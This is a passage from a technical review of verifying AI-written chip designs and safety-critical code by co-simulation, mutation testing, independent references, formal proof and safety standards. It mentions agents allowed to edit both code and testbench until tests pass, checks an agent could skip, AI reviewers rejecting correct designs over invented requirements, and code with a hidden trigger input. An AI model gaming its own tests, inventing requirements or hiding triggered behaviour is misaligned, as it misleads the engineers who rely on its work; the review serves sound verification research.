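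Separating the agents that write the design and the reference didn't clearly produce better designs either. Wu and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna to compare their single agent with an adapted version of ChipMATE on BEHAVE-Eval. The two systems produced correct designs about equally often, and the single agent cost less. The single agent did better when it also wrote a reference than when it wrote only the design, so writing a reference did seem worthwhile. The comparison measured only the quality of the final designs, so the blind agents might still have produced fewer false matches.

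### Wrong designs that pass

*AutoVeriFix* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2025) measured false matches directly. The experiment used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old, but it helps distinguish shared errors from faults that the tests never reached.

In AutoVeriFix, an AI model writes a Python reference and test inputs from the task description. If the inputs exercise less than 85% of the reference's lines, the system gives the model the parts they missed, and the model writes more inputs. The system then runs the reference to get the expected outputs. A second AI model writes the Verilog design and revises it until its outputs match the expected ones. Unlike ChipMATE, AutoVeriFix never changes the reference in response to a mismatch.

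Tan and colleagues then calculated the share of passing designs that were wrong:

share wrong = 1 − (number of correct designs / number of designs that passed)

On RTLLM v2.0, a set of 50 hardware tasks, 28.4% of the GPT-4 designs that passed were wrong when the system used only the first set of test inputs. Adding inputs to raise coverage reduced that share to 7.6%. Across four benchmarks, the share fell from 22–29% to less than 9%. With GPT-3.5, it fell from about 30% to less than 12%.

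A follow-up, *AutoVeriFix+* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026), reduced the share on RTLLM v2.0 to 2.0%. The new system records the path each test takes through the Verilog code, then uses a solver to find inputs that would take a different branch. Branch coverage rose from 81.9% with the original inputs to 89.7% with coverage feedback and 98.3% with the solver.

Most of the original false matches therefore came from faults that the tests had not reached, since more inputs can't expose an error that the reference shares. In the experiment by Hamidi and colleagues, the main problem was instead wrong expected answers. Extra inputs were much more useful for AutoVeriFix because it calculated its expected answers by running a reference that was usually correct.

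Comparing the designs with the reference also improved them. On RTLLM v2.0, GPT-4's first submitted design was correct 52.4% of the time when the system repaired only syntax errors. Feedback about mismatches raised this to 74.6%, and adding a record of the design's internal steps raised it to 79.0%.

Tan and colleagues inspected the designs by hand and found that every design that failed the comparison was wrong. This is surprising because 1.4% to 6% of the references were also wrong, depending on the benchmark, and a correct design should fail against a wrong reference if the tests expose the difference. One explanation is that GPT-4 wrote no correct design for the tasks on which its reference was wrong, which would fit the overlap in BEHAVE. Another is that the tests never exposed those differences.

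Newer AI models also write designs with faults that ordinary tests miss. Wu and colleagues describe a design by GPT-5.6 Luna that gave the right output for all 8,200 inputs in the standard tests. A solver-guided search then found a sequence of inputs that made it fail. The circuit should have saved a waiting time when an operation began, but it read the value again after the calculation, when the value could have changed. When the researchers gave the agent this search in place of its own testbench, it produced more correct designs at a lower cost.

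### A correct design that fails

Shen, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *VHDLSuite*, describe the opposite failure. They used AI models to translate hardware designs and their testbenches from Verilog into VHDL, another widely used hardware language. One task was a 64-bit Johnson counter, a circuit that shifts its bits one place to the right at each clock tick and puts the opposite of the old last bit at the front. If it starts with all zeros, its first 20 bits are ones after 20 ticks.

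The translated design was correct from the start, but the testbench rejected it three times:

1. In the first version, the testbench reported four mismatches. It waited too long before reading some outputs, and one expected value had too many bits set to one.
2. The AI model removed the extra waits, which left one mismatch.
3. It then reworded some comments, so the same mismatch remained.
4. Finally, it corrected the expected value, and the design passed all 132 comparisons.

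The design's logic never changed. If the researchers had allowed fewer rounds, they would have discarded the task as too difficult to translate.

Shen and colleagues suggest calculating the expected values with a separate algorithm instead of listing them by hand. A few lines of code would be enough for the Johnson counter. They expect this to help less with circuits that have complicated sequences of states, because a reference for such a circuit can be almost as hard to write as the design.

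### How good are AI-written references?

Estimates of how well AI models write references vary widely. *ChipBench* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 AI models on 44 hardware modules and compared each Python reference with a trusted Verilog design on more than 1,000 random inputs. Most of the stronger models wrote correct references for 33% to 43% of the self-contained modules in one attempt. They wrote correct references for none of the modules that rely on other modules and for at most one of the nine processor parts.

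| AI model | How it worked | Tasks | Correct references |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | one attempt | ChipBench, self-contained modules | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | one attempt | ChipBench, processor parts | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | one attempt | VerilogEval v2 | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | up to 60 turns with tools | VerilogEval v2 | 99.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | up to 60 turns with tools | BEHAVE-Eval | 90.0% |

In the ChipMATE experiments, GPT-5.5 wrote correct Verilog designs for 84.7% of the VerilogEval tasks but correct Python references for only 61.5%, even though AI models are trained on much more Python than Verilog. In ChipBench, Yu and colleagues conclude that models know Python but lack knowledge of how to model hardware in it.

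Part of the difficulty is that Python behaves differently from hardware. In the adder, an 8-bit result can't hold 300, but Python's whole numbers have no such limit, so whoever writes the reference has to remember to cap the result. A circuit's registers also change together at each clock tick, but Python runs one statement at a time. A program that updates one register too early can use the new value where the hardware would still use the old one.

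Special training can teach an AI model these details. ChipMATE's Python agent has 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside an AI model. After training, it wrote correct references for 82.4% of the VerilogEval tasks in one attempt, up from 48.0% before. The much larger GPT-5.5 scored well below 82.4%.

Several differences could explain why BEHAVE's results are so much higher. Its agents can run their code, compare it with the design and correct it. Their references don't have to reproduce the hardware's timing. Wu and colleagues also tested newer AI models and corrected inconsistencies in the older benchmarks. Nobody has tested these differences one at a time, so it's hard to tell how much each contributes.

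Tools and extra turns are not enough on their own to improve references. In the ChipMATE experiments, the untrained Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters wrote correct references for 48.0% of the VerilogEval tasks in one attempt. In BEHAVE, where it had tools and extra turns, it did so for only 40.4%. The score of the version with 4 billion parameters fell from 46.8% to 28.8%. An agent has to be able to use the tools well, and BEHAVE also required it to write a design in the same session.

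The share of references counted as correct also depends on how researchers judge them. Tan and colleagues reported that 94% to 98.6% of GPT-4's references were correct, a much higher share than the newer GPT-5.5 achieved in the ChipMATE experiments. Their system let GPT-4 try to repair syntax errors, and they may have used a less demanding test than an exact match at every clock tick.

Some of the higher figures also depend on correct answers from outside the system, which a team designing a new circuit may not have. In *ChatModel*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025) had AI agents build references one module at a time in SystemC, a C++ library for modelling hardware. With GPT-4o, at least one of five references was correct for 89.6% of tasks, up from 30.6% with a plain request. But the system tested and repaired each module with user-supplied test cases. In the ChipBench project, Yu and colleagues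 similarly raised the success rate to about 50% on a separate set of 100 designs by reporting mismatches with the trusted design over several rounds.

Even a capable AI model can't always work out what a vague specification was supposed to mean. One sorting task that Wu and colleagues adapted required numbers in ascending order but didn't specify which end of the output should hold the smallest. The original testbench required it in the lowest bits. An agent that chose the opposite order for its reference would fail the benchmark despite following the written instructions. If its design used the same order, its own comparison would still show a match.

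## How can the independence of a checker be tested and improved?

If an agent writes code that sorts numbers in the wrong order and a reference that does the same, the two will match on every run. Finding the mistake takes something independent of both, such as a separate reading of the specification, another way of computing the answer, or a second judge. Engineers can also plant faults to see whether the checker detects them. This is often the easiest test, but it doesn't show whether the checker shares the design's errors.

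### Planting faults

In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of a correct design, each with one small change, and runs the testbench on every copy. The result is a mutation score:

mutation score = mutants rejected / mutants that behave differently from the original

For the capped adder, one mutant might replace `sum > 255` with `sum > 256`. A testbench rejects it only if some test has a sum of 256 and expects 255. Another mutant might replace `sum > 255` with `sum >= 255`. No testbench can reject that one, because both versions output 255 when the sum is 255, so it shouldn't count. *AssertLLM2* (2026), a benchmark with faulty designs, uses a formal tool to remove such equivalent mutants.

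*GateTruth* (Bhadra, 2026) measured the mutation scores of the public testbenches in RTLLM v2.0, the set of 50 hardware tasks used to evaluate AutoVeriFix. For 72% of the 46 designs fit to test, the testbench rejected fewer than 95% of the mutants. Three testbenches rejected none, and two of these accepted a design whose main output was inverted. Studies that count a design as correct because it passes these testbenches may therefore overstate their results.

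The score becomes less informative once people work towards it. Bhadra revised ten other testbenches, which had a median score of 77.5%, to reach 95%. Under a stricter count, seven of the ten fell below 95% again, partly because the revision had wrongly excluded some mutants as equivalent.

A testbench can also score high when the design and its reference share an error. Suppose the adder and its reference both drop the ninth bit. A mutant that subtracts instead of adding will differ from the reference almost at once, and so will most other mutants. The testbench scores well but accepts 44 for 200 plus 100. Mutation testing shows whether the inputs reach a fault and whether the comparison detects it, but it assumes the original design is correct.

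Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, asked 12 AI models to judge hardware designs by reading the code. On the same 42 designs, they missed 28 of 504 real bugs from AI-written code, but only 9 of 504 mutants (planted faults). Mahmud suggests that a swapped operator stands out more than an AI-written bug, which sits in code that looks right. The gap may be different for co-simulation, which compares behavior instead of reading code. *BugGen 2.0* (2026) uses the surrounding code to create more varied faults than a fixed list of changes allows. It limits how many mutants it runs because each one needs its own simulation.

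### Testing the checker on imperfect designs

Mutation testing starts from a correct design, which a new project doesn't have. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CorrectBench*, used a group of possibly faulty designs instead. GPT-4o wrote a testbench divided into scenarios, then wrote 20 designs from the same specification. The system ran every design through every scenario and applied these rules:

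1. If at least 70% of the designs fail a scenario, its expected answer is probably wrong, so the system rejects the testbench.
2. If more than 25% of the designs pass every scenario, the system accepts the testbench anyway.
3. After a rejection, the AI model receives a list of the suspect scenarios and corrects the testbench. After three failed corrections the system starts again, up to ten times.

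The verdict was right for 88.85% of 1,560 testbenches of known quality. A testbench counted as good if it accepted the correct design and gave the right verdict on at least eight of ten mutants. The full system produced a good testbench for 70% of 156 tasks, but for only 55% of those involving circuits with memory. An earlier system managed 52% overall, and a plain request 33%. About 79% of the testbenches accepted the correct design, which illustrates Zheng and colleagues' warning that a testbench can do so and still fail to reject faulty ones.

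The method requires at least 20 extra designs per task. It also assumes that most of them won't make the same mistake in the same scenario, because Qiu and colleagues expect the errors to be "randomly distributed". The experiments with repeated AI-written programs give reason to doubt this. In the coding-agent version of the 1986 experiment, 18 of 48 programs appear to have shared one set of failures. Mahmud also asked three AI models to judge each design five times, and they gave the same verdict all five times on 93% to 94% of the designs.

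If many of the designs share the same error, the method can make a checker worse. Suppose 16 of the 20 adders drop the ninth bit. A checker with the same mistake agrees with all 16, and the system accepts it. A correct checker expects 255 for 200 plus 100, so 80% of the designs fail that scenario and only 20% pass everything. The system then rejects the correct checker and asks the AI model to change it. Using several AI models to write the designs should reduce this risk, although their failures also overlap.

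### Writing the checker from the specification alone

Hiding the design keeps its author's mistakes out of the checker, and it helped AI models detect more faults in the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues. *A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs* (Kong, Abdelwahab and colleagues, 2026) applies the same separation in VeriRefine, a system that writes hardware designs. An AI model turns the specification into a test plan and then into test inputs, including a random sequence of 80 or 200 clock ticks. The model doesn't see the design or the benchmark's testbench and reference.

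With Claude Sonnet 4.6, VeriRefine failed to solve six of 206 benchmark tasks. Kong and colleagues attribute three of these failures to the benchmarks:

- For a divider, `radix2_div`, the official testbench requires a handshake signal that the specification never mentions.
- For `Prob099`, the testbench connects to two outputs that the benchmark's own reference doesn't have, so the simulation stops before testing anything.
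- For a frequency divider, the testbench and specification use different module names. The testbench also assumes division by six, which the specification doesn't state.

VeriRefine's own testbench accepted the `radix2_div` and `Prob099` designs that the official tests rejected. Acceptance alone doesn't prove that the designs were right, since the same AI model wrote both the designs and the testbench, but anyone can confirm the contradictions by reading the benchmark files.

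Using separate authors can't remove the ambiguity in the specification of another task, `serial2parallel`. The circuit collects eight bits one at a time, then raises a signal to show that the complete number is ready. The specification allows the signal to rise either in the same tick as the eighth bit or in the next one, but the official testbench accepts only the later tick. As with ChipMATE's two agents, separate authors may still choose the same reading and never notice the other.

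VeriRefine checks for misreadings of the specification before it writes any Verilog. The AI model lists how each signal should behave and quotes the sentence in the specification that requires that behavior, and a program checks the list. On RTLLM v2.0, this step raised the share of correct designs from 64% to 82%, and repairs after simulation raised it to 94%. The check didn't help with `serial2parallel`, because both readings fit the specification.

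The whole process used about 3 million tokens (the units of text that AI models process) for the 50 RTLLM tasks, about 50 times as many as asking for the designs directly. The system's 98.1% success rate on VerilogEval is weaker evidence for the method than it appears, because the right answers came from the benchmark's trusted reference and only the inputs came from the specification alone.

### Computing the answer another way

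A reference written in a different style can expose a mistake even when both authors make it. Suppose the designer and the reference's author both forget that an 8-bit adder can't output a sum above 255. For 200 plus 100, the RTL design gives 44 and a Python reference gives 300, so the comparison reports a mismatch. But if both authors think the specification requires dropping the ninth bit, the Python author will drop it deliberately, both versions will give 44, and the comparison will report no mismatch.

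*Faver* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested references that describe a circuit's function rather than its structure. For example, if the specification describes a network of multipliers and adders that performs a convolution (a sum of products), the AI model writes a Python function that computes the convolution. A fixed template calls the function once per clock tick and stores any values the circuit must remember. Faver also chooses test inputs by its own method, in which the AI model plans the cases and a set of rules adds resets and checks the size of the numbers.

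The table shows the percentage of final designs that were correct:

| AI model and benchmark | No check | Plain Python testbench | With Faver's template | With template and Faver's inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, VerilogEval | 83 | 83 | 83 | 85 |
| Kimi K2, VerilogEval | 74 | 74 | 75 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-R1, RTLLM | 74 | 74 | 80 | 83 |
| Kimi K2, RTLLM | 67 | 69 | 71 | 74 |

Python on its own made almost no difference. The template added 2.75 points on average over no check, and the full system added 6.25. The extra 3.5 points, more than half of the gain, came from better inputs.

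Mu and colleagues also give a formula for how much a match is worth. If a fraction *x* of designs are correct, and the checker accepts a correct design with probability *a* and a wrong one with probability *b*, then:

share of accepted designs that are correct = *xa* / (*xa* + (1 − *x*)*b*)

If 80% of designs are correct and the checker accepts 90% of those, then 97% of accepted designs are correct when the checker accepts one wrong design in ten, but only 88% are when it accepts half of the wrong ones. Errors shared by the reference and the design make the checker accept more wrong designs. Faver's gains could come from accepting fewer wrong designs, accepting more correct ones, or giving better feedback for repairs. The experiment doesn't show whether the references and designs contained different mistakes.

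Some evidence suggests that a higher-level reference isn't enough to make a checker independent. BEHAVE's references were also untimed, yet those written by Qwen3.8-27B failed on almost all the tasks where its designs failed. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson found that even different errors can make programs fail on the same special cases. But comparison with the Intel 486 exposed the Pentium's fault partly because the 486 used a different method of division. Experiments therefore support changing the reference's level as a way to get more designs right, but the claim that this makes errors less likely to coincide still rests mostly on argument and individual cases.

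### A second look at tests that passed

The remedies so far change the checker or test it. In *Verify the Verifier*, Sanchez Villalobos, Quinn and colleagues (2026) added another judge after the checker had reported a pass. They used four blocks from OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, with the project's own testbenches, which have known gaps. For example, the scoreboard for a block that produces pulses ignores any pulse whose period differs from the expected one, so it misses a fault that changes the period.

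The system works in five steps:

1. It reruns the passing tests and records every signal in the block, including internal ones.
2. An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, compares the recording with the specification and lists contradictions. It doesn't see the code.
3. The AI model turns the contradictions into assertions, precise statements about signals that should always hold. For this step it sees an excerpt of the code, which it may use for names and conditions but not for the required behaviour.
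4. A formal tool searches for inputs that violate each assertion.
5. The AI model turns those inputs into a test that engineers can run.

In the second step, Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues ask the AI model which behaviours don't match the specification. They don't ask whether a behaviour is allowed, because that would invite the model to find a reading of the specification that excuses it.

To measure the effect, they inserted 564 faults, of which 241 passed every test. They then removed duplicates, changes with no effect, faults that the tests never exercised and cases that the tools couldn't handle, which left 68. The AI model flagged 55 of these, and the formal tool confirmed 41. When the AI model wrote assertions from only the specification and a list of signals, without the recordings, it caught 11. One of the missed faults kept an alert from going off, and a missing event is harder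 to notice in a recording than a wrong value.

On the four original blocks, the AI model reported nine contradictions, all of them real differences between OpenTitan's documentation and its design, so in that sense it raised no false alarms. The assertions were less reliable. Of 167, 71 caught an inserted fault and 86 also failed on the original design, often because they restated a documented requirement that the original didn't follow. The researchers could discard those 86 automatically because they had the original. A real project has no fault-free version, so an engineer would have to examine each failed assertion.

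The faulty designs took a median of 9.6 minutes and about 640,000 tokens each, which costs little compared with a respin. However, people wrote the designs and testbenches, and the faults were planted, so the experiment doesn't show how well an AI model would notice that it had misread the specification for a design it wrote itself.

### Reviewers that reject correct designs

A simpler second judge reads the specification and the code without running anything. Mahmud tested this on 114 pairs of small hardware designs, each with one correct and one faulty version. Most of the faults came from AI-written code. Eleven of the 12 AI models accepted at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but they varied widely in how many correct designs they rejected:

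| AI model | Faulty designs accepted | Correct designs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% |

False alarms matter more when most designs are correct. Suppose 50 of 1,000 designs are faulty. At these rates, GPT-5.4 would flag about 48 of the faulty designs and 275 correct ones, so about 85% of its warnings would be false. Claude Haiku 5.5 would also flag about 48 faulty designs, but only about 17 correct ones.

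Some reviewers rejected correct designs because they misapplied the rules of Verilog, and others because they invented timing or reset requirements that weren't in the specification. Asking an AI model to give its reasons before its verdict helped the weaker reviewers, raising GPT-4.1's accuracy from 70% to 86%. A majority vote over five answers from the same model didn't help, and a majority vote of three models from different companies only matched the best single reviewer, at 97.4%.

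A checker can correctly reject a design but give the wrong reason. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both flagged a design with a faulty reset, but blamed a piece of legal code. An engineer who followed that explanation could change the wrong line.

### Proving a property for every input

Proof avoids the problem of choosing test inputs, and AI models have greatly reduced the work it takes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The work started from existing fuzz tests, small programs that feed random inputs to a library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of these programs, for every input under 64 MB. They show that, in a mathematical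 model of the computer it runs on, each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

The Russian technology site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that the proofs came to about 180 million lines, and that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that random testing had missed. Nobody has to read those lines to trust them. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a small, separately verified program checks each proof and rejects any invalid ones, so it doesn't matter if the AI model sometimes writes nonsense.

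It still matters who wrote the property. An adder that gives 44 for 200 plus 100 never crashes, so it would pass a proof of normal exit. Such errors are called logic bugs, and Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that they rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. A stronger property would require the adder to give 255 whenever the sum exceeds 255. But if the property's author thinks the adder should drop the ninth bit, the proof will confirm a wrong answer for each of the 32,640 pairs of inputs whose sum exceeds 255.

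The proofs for the 123 libraries largely avoid this danger, because the property they prove, that the code does not crash, hardly depends on how anyone reads a specification. For the same reason, they establish little about whether the outputs are right. OpenNET also describes a more demanding proof, that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression software follows its published standard. That requirement came from outside the project, but someone still had to translate the standard correctly into a formal statement.

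Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a formal-verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that because proofs have become easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to the specification and the assumptions behind it. They add that a formal model can also serve as an executable reference, as Amazon's Lean version of Cedar does. A person who checks such a model improves both the proof and the comparison with the code.

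### Where human effort helps most

A team that lets AI models write most of the code may have only a few days of an engineer's time for each component. The engineer could use that time to clarify the specification, write or check the reference, or decide which program is wrong after a mismatch. None of these experiments compared the benefits of giving each task the same number of hours, so ranking them takes some judgement.

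The specification is usually the best place to start, because a mistake there can cause errors in the design, the reference, the review and the proof at once. VeriRefine left six tasks unsolved, four of them because the specification was ambiguous or contradicted the official tests. In BEHAVE, human reviewers found problems that comparing two references had missed, often in the description of the interface or of what the circuit had to remember. Reviewers can therefore concentrate on bit order, behaviour after a reset, output timing and what happens at limits.

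A clear specification doesn't prevent every shared error. The requirement in the missile-interception program was unambiguous, but some coding agents still used the wrong circle. For difficult calculations like this, a human-written reference is more useful. Pairs of one human-written and one AI-written program did best on two of the three problems that Almeida and colleagues studied. Writing a whole reference can take almost as much work as the design, so an engineer with little time might write only the hard part, such as the function that finds the smallest circle.

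Engineers can also supply the test cases. In *DS2SC-Agent* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), people entered fixed parameters and test cases in a template that the AI agent could not change. However, another agent read the generated code before writing the testbench, and a debugging agent could change both the code and the testbench until the tests passed. Human-written test cases give less protection if an AI agent can change the code that applies them.

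Someone has to rule on mismatches, because agents left to settle them can break a correct design, as they did in an early version of ChipMATE. But spending more time on these rulings won't reveal an error that both programs share, because it produces no mismatch. False alarms also add to the work, which is a reason to measure a reviewer's rejection rate before relying on that reviewer.

A ruling is most valuable when the engineer adds it to the specification. In the `serial2parallel` task, adding one sentence about when the signal should rise would settle the question for the design, the reference and every later test.

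## What can co-simulation contribute to a safety argument for AI-written code?

When software controls a car's brakes or an aircraft's engines, its developers have to convince an assessor or a regulator that it is safe enough to use. In a safety argument, they state their claim, the evidence for it, and the assumptions that connect the two. Co-simulation can supply part of the evidence. However, safety standards have rules about who may produce that evidence, and life-critical systems need failure rates lower than testing can usually demonstrate.

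### Who has to be independent of whom

DO-178C applies to aircraft software and DO-254 to aircraft electronics. ISO 26262 covers road vehicles, and IEC 61508 covers industrial control systems and fields that have no standard of their own. They attach independence to different activities:

| Standard | Activity | Who has to be separate |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C and DO-254 | verifying a design or program against its requirements | the verifier and the developer, though a tool may do the verifying |
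| ISO 26262 | reviewing and assessing the safety work | another person, team or department, depending on the risk |
| IEC 61508 | assessing functional safety | another person, department or organisation, depending on the risk |

DO-178C has five levels, set by the worst effect a failure could have. It requires independence for 30 of the 71 objectives at level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, but for only two of 26 at level D, where the effect would be minor. *Independent verification of safety critical software*, from the verification tool vendor LDRA, describes the purpose of independence as removing biases that developers overlook. Where DO-178C requires independence for the most detailed tests, the person who wrote the code may not also write its test cases, which applies the chip industry's two-team rule to individuals.

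ISO 26262 recommends a form of co-simulation called back-to-back testing, most strongly for the two highest of its four risk levels. The test compares the code with an executable model of the software. It can show that the coding step added no errors, which would also be useful if an AI did the coding. But engineers have usually written or generated the code from the executable model, so a mistake in the model ends up in the code too, and the test can't show that the model was right.

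IEC 61508 requires safety assessors to be more independent of the developers as the required safety level rises. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* reproduces the standard's table, which runs from an independent person to an independent organisation. According to Omron, a group inside the same company can count as an independent organisation if its management and resources are separate from the developers'. These rules don't cover whoever writes the reference model. The standard separately lists diverse programs as a technique for systems in service. Developers can write these programs from the same specification or from different ones, but only different specifications protect against an error in a specification.

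Two sessions of one AI model don't fit any of these definitions well, because the second session is not another person and has no separate manager or department. DO-178C's allowance for tools looks more promising, but a tool that replaces a human check may itself need approval. Two engineers who used the same AI model, one for the code and the other for the reference, would arguably satisfy the wording because two people are responsible. But programs written by the same AI model tend to fail on the same inputs, so this would defeat much of the purpose. An assessor would need to know which AI model wrote each program and what it had access to, as well as who was in charge.

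### Qualifying a tool or checking its output

Tool qualification means collecting evidence that a tool is reliable enough for its job. DO-178C requires it when a tool removes, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies the output. DO-254 lets developers skip further assessment of a tool if they assess its output independently. Under ISO 26262, how much qualification a tool needs depends on whether a fault in the tool could affect the product and how likely the developers are to notice it.

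*Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs* (Seres, 2025) judges that qualifying an AI model itself is not currently feasible under DO-330, the aviation standard for tools. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that accepting AI-written code with minimal review offers no path to certification under DO-178C, IEC 61508 or ISO 26262. The remaining option is to verify the code the model produces.

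The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) endorsed that option in a September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific regulators. EASA (2026) wrote that AI-based tools may not need qualification if their outputs are "fully and independently verified". If a safety-related activity relies on an output without such verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. The paper doesn't mention AI-written code, but the principle applies naturally to it.

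Co-simulation may not check the code "fully", because random tests leave most inputs untried, or "independently", because an AI-written reference may share the design's errors. If engineers stop reading the code because the comparison passes, they are also relying on the reference, the stimulus generator and the scoreboard. DO-178C may then require them to qualify the testbench as a verification tool. The requirements for such a tool are lighter than those for a tool that writes the code, because a faulty testbench can miss an error but can't add one to the code. A short reference that an engineer can read in full is easier to defend than a large one.

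The developers also need control over the check. *Generation and Verification* (2026), which describes an AI assistant for automotive software, argues that a check is unreliable if an agent can skip it, so its developers can run the verification tool directly at any time. In the same work, generated C code scored better on automated checkers than engineers' production code, which the researchers attribute to the checkers' scoring criteria rather than to better code.

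### New guidance

Several standards bodies have begun to address AI as a development tool. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers the use of AI to design and develop safety functions. The newer ISO/IEC TS 22440 series also covers using AI to verify those functions, according to BSI, the British standards body. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026) lists ISO 22440 as a draft with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

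The third edition of IEC 61508 is also close to publication. Voting on its first part had closed by 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The changes listed in IEC (2026) include a clarification about AI and new requirements on levels of independence, but IEC (2026) refers readers to other documents for more guidance.

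The rules that EASA proposed in November 2025 and the draft guidance it published in June 2026 deal mainly with systems that use AI in operation. But an AI-written control routine may contain no AI, in which case it is ordinary software once it is in the aircraft, and the ordinary standards apply.

### How low a failure rate can testing show?

The 3/*p* rule also works in reverse, as a limit on the failure rate *p* of a program that has passed *N* independent tests. The highest rate still reasonably consistent with a perfect record is the one that gives a 5% chance of passing them all:

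1. (1 − *p*)^*N* = 0.05
2. *N* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*N*

Engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3/*N*, because a perfect record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring if the rate were any higher.

The bound holds only if the tests resemble real use, the checker notices every failure, and the program stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a correction can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit on how much harm the new fault could do. After each correction, the developers need another long run without failures before they can make the same claim.

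The most often quoted target for civil airliners is fewer than 10^−9 catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini show that this isn't excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Showing by testing that a system meets the target would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system had a failure probability of 10^−9 per ten-hour flight, and 10,000 copies ran at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average to appear.

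Another statistical approach leads to a similar conclusion. Littlewood and Strigini argue that an observer who has no prior opinion about a program, and then sees it run for *t* hours without failing, should give it a 50% chance of running for another *t* hours. To conclude after 1,000 hours of testing that the program has an even chance of lasting a million hours, the observer would have to be nearly convinced of that before the tests began.

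A good record on earlier projects only modestly supports such a belief. If a development method has succeeded in all *n* of its projects, and the observer started with no opinion, the probability that the next project succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes that is about 92%. An AI model can write far more than ten programs, but each one counts only if someone has shown that it met the same extreme requirement. The new task must also resemble the old ones, and a new version of the AI model may behave differently.

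The standards reflect these limits. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes guidance that omits methods of predicting software reliability because their results do not deserve confidence. It also notes that IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, most strongly at the highest safety level, but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Why the rates can't simply be multiplied

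Developers can multiply the failure rates of two programs to get a very low combined rate only if the programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli show how much this assumption can matter with an example of three programs that vote once per second and each fail on one input in a million. If the failures are independent, the system fails with a probability of about 10^−8 in an hour. Without that assumption, the probability could be anywhere from zero to about 10^−2.

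Testing can't show which figure is right. In another of their examples, each program fails about once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would probably show no joint failures, and the developers might wrongly conclude that the programs were independent.

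A weaker but safer calculation avoids multiplication. If the comparison covers the whole output, a failure of the design can escape only when the reference is wrong too. Therefore:

design's failure rate ≤ mismatch rate + reference's failure rate

Co-simulation can limit the first term to 3/*N*. Limiting the second term requires separate evidence about the reference, such as years of use by other people or proofs of its properties. This is a strong reason to prefer an established reference where one exists.

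### Software that suits the method

Co-simulation suits software with defined inputs, observable outputs and a specification precise enough to determine the right answer. Several common kinds of software meet these conditions, though each needs a suitable comparison:

- A parser turns text or data into a structure, or rejects it. The testbench can compare both the structure and the decision to reject, as long as the specification covers malformed input.
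- A codec compresses data and restores it. Some video standards define exactly what a decoder must output, so two decoders should match bit for bit. Two correct encoders can produce different files, so the testbench has to decode each file and check the result.
- A numerical routine may round differently from its reference. The engineers have to choose a tolerance, and an error smaller than the tolerance will pass.
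- A control law computes a command from measurements, often using values it remembers from earlier steps. The tests therefore need realistic sequences of inputs as well as separate ones.

Co-simulation is a poor fit for open-ended tasks, such as summarising a report, because they have no single right answer to use as a reference. It can check the calculations behind a user interface, but not whether a pilot will understand the display.

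Some properties also need separate checks because they don't show up in the outputs being compared. An untimed reference can't show that a routine always finishes before its deadline. A password check might stop at the first wrong character and still give the right yes/no answer every time, but an attacker could use its response time to work out how many characters were correct.

Deliberately hidden behaviour is harder still to detect. Suppose a program works correctly unless it receives one particular 64-bit number. Random tests will almost certainly miss that number, and the 3/*N* bound gives little assurance because it covers inputs that arise in ordinary use, while an attacker can choose the input. Running a separately written reference beside the program in service would reveal the behaviour when that number arrived, unless the reference contained the same behaviour. The system would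 then need a safe response to the mismatch, such as the disconnection used for the A310's slats and flaps.

### An argument for a cruise-control routine

In *Generating Automotive Code*, Kirchner and Knoll (2025) had AI models write code for adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle ahead, and checked the code with tests and simulation. Suppose a carmaker wants to use such a routine. Fifty times a second, the routine receives the car's speed, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the rate at which the gap is closing, and returns an acceleration command.

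The carmaker claims that the routine returns the command its specification requires, within a stated tolerance, throughout normal driving. An engineer who has not seen the code writes a short reference from the specification. The argument then needs six steps:

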